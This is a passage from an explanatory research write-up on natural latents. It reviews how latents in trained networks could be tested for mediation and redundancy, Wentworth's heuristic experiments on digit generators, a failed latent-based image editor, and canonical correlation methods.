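### What has been tested directly

No published experiment appears to have measured the mediation and redundancy errors of a feature in a trained network. The 2026 series on Gaussian natural latents proposed testing whether shared modes drop out one at a time as two views move apart, but no one appears to have shown this. The studies above describe shapes inside individual models, and a clear shape could still be a poor summary of what two parts of the world share.

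Directly testing a candidate latent from a network against Wentworth and Lorell's definitions requires two views, such as distant patches of an image. A researcher could estimate the redundancy error by predicting the latent from one patch, then from both, and comparing the remaining uncertainty. Mediation is harder to test because the patches have many dimensions. A simple first check, as with clusters, is whether the canonical correlations between the patches disappear once the latent is known, though the patches could still be related nonlinearly.

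Wentworth has done a rough version of this with a small network that generates images of handwritten digits. Using a linear approximation around one image, he calculated how each part of the image responds to small changes in the network's input. Parts that weren't next to each other depended strongly on the same few input directions, and were roughly independent once those directions were held fixed. The ways a given image could vary were also roughly the same in two separately trained networks. These results are encouraging for the linear picture near a single image, but Wentworth described the work as heuristic testing, without predictions carefully derived from the theory.

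In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on a more ambitious project, an image editor whose controls would be natural latents inside an image generator. They wanted it to allow edits such as moving one person's head. The editor didn't work very well, and they later called the project a major mistake because it had taught them so little. They had deliberately tried the quickest approach at every step, so the failure is only weak evidence against the theory.

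By the end of 2025 their main focus had moved away from natural latents. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth (2025) says that how networks represent the structure of their environment is a wide-open question, less well understood than the physical side of the theory. He suggests training different architectures on images or video of physical systems and checking whether the networks' representations converge.

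Some of the tools for a direct test already exist. Researchers often use canonical correlation analysis to compare two networks' activations on the same inputs. High correlations are evidence for universality, but not for redundancy, because both networks have seen the whole input. *Fruit of Preterition*, a working draft, uses a nonlinear version of the analysis to split the information passing through a network's hidden layer into separate modes. It measures how much information each mode carries about the input and how well the mode predicts the output. Applying such a method to networks trained on pairs of views at increasing distances could show whether modes disappear in the predicted order.
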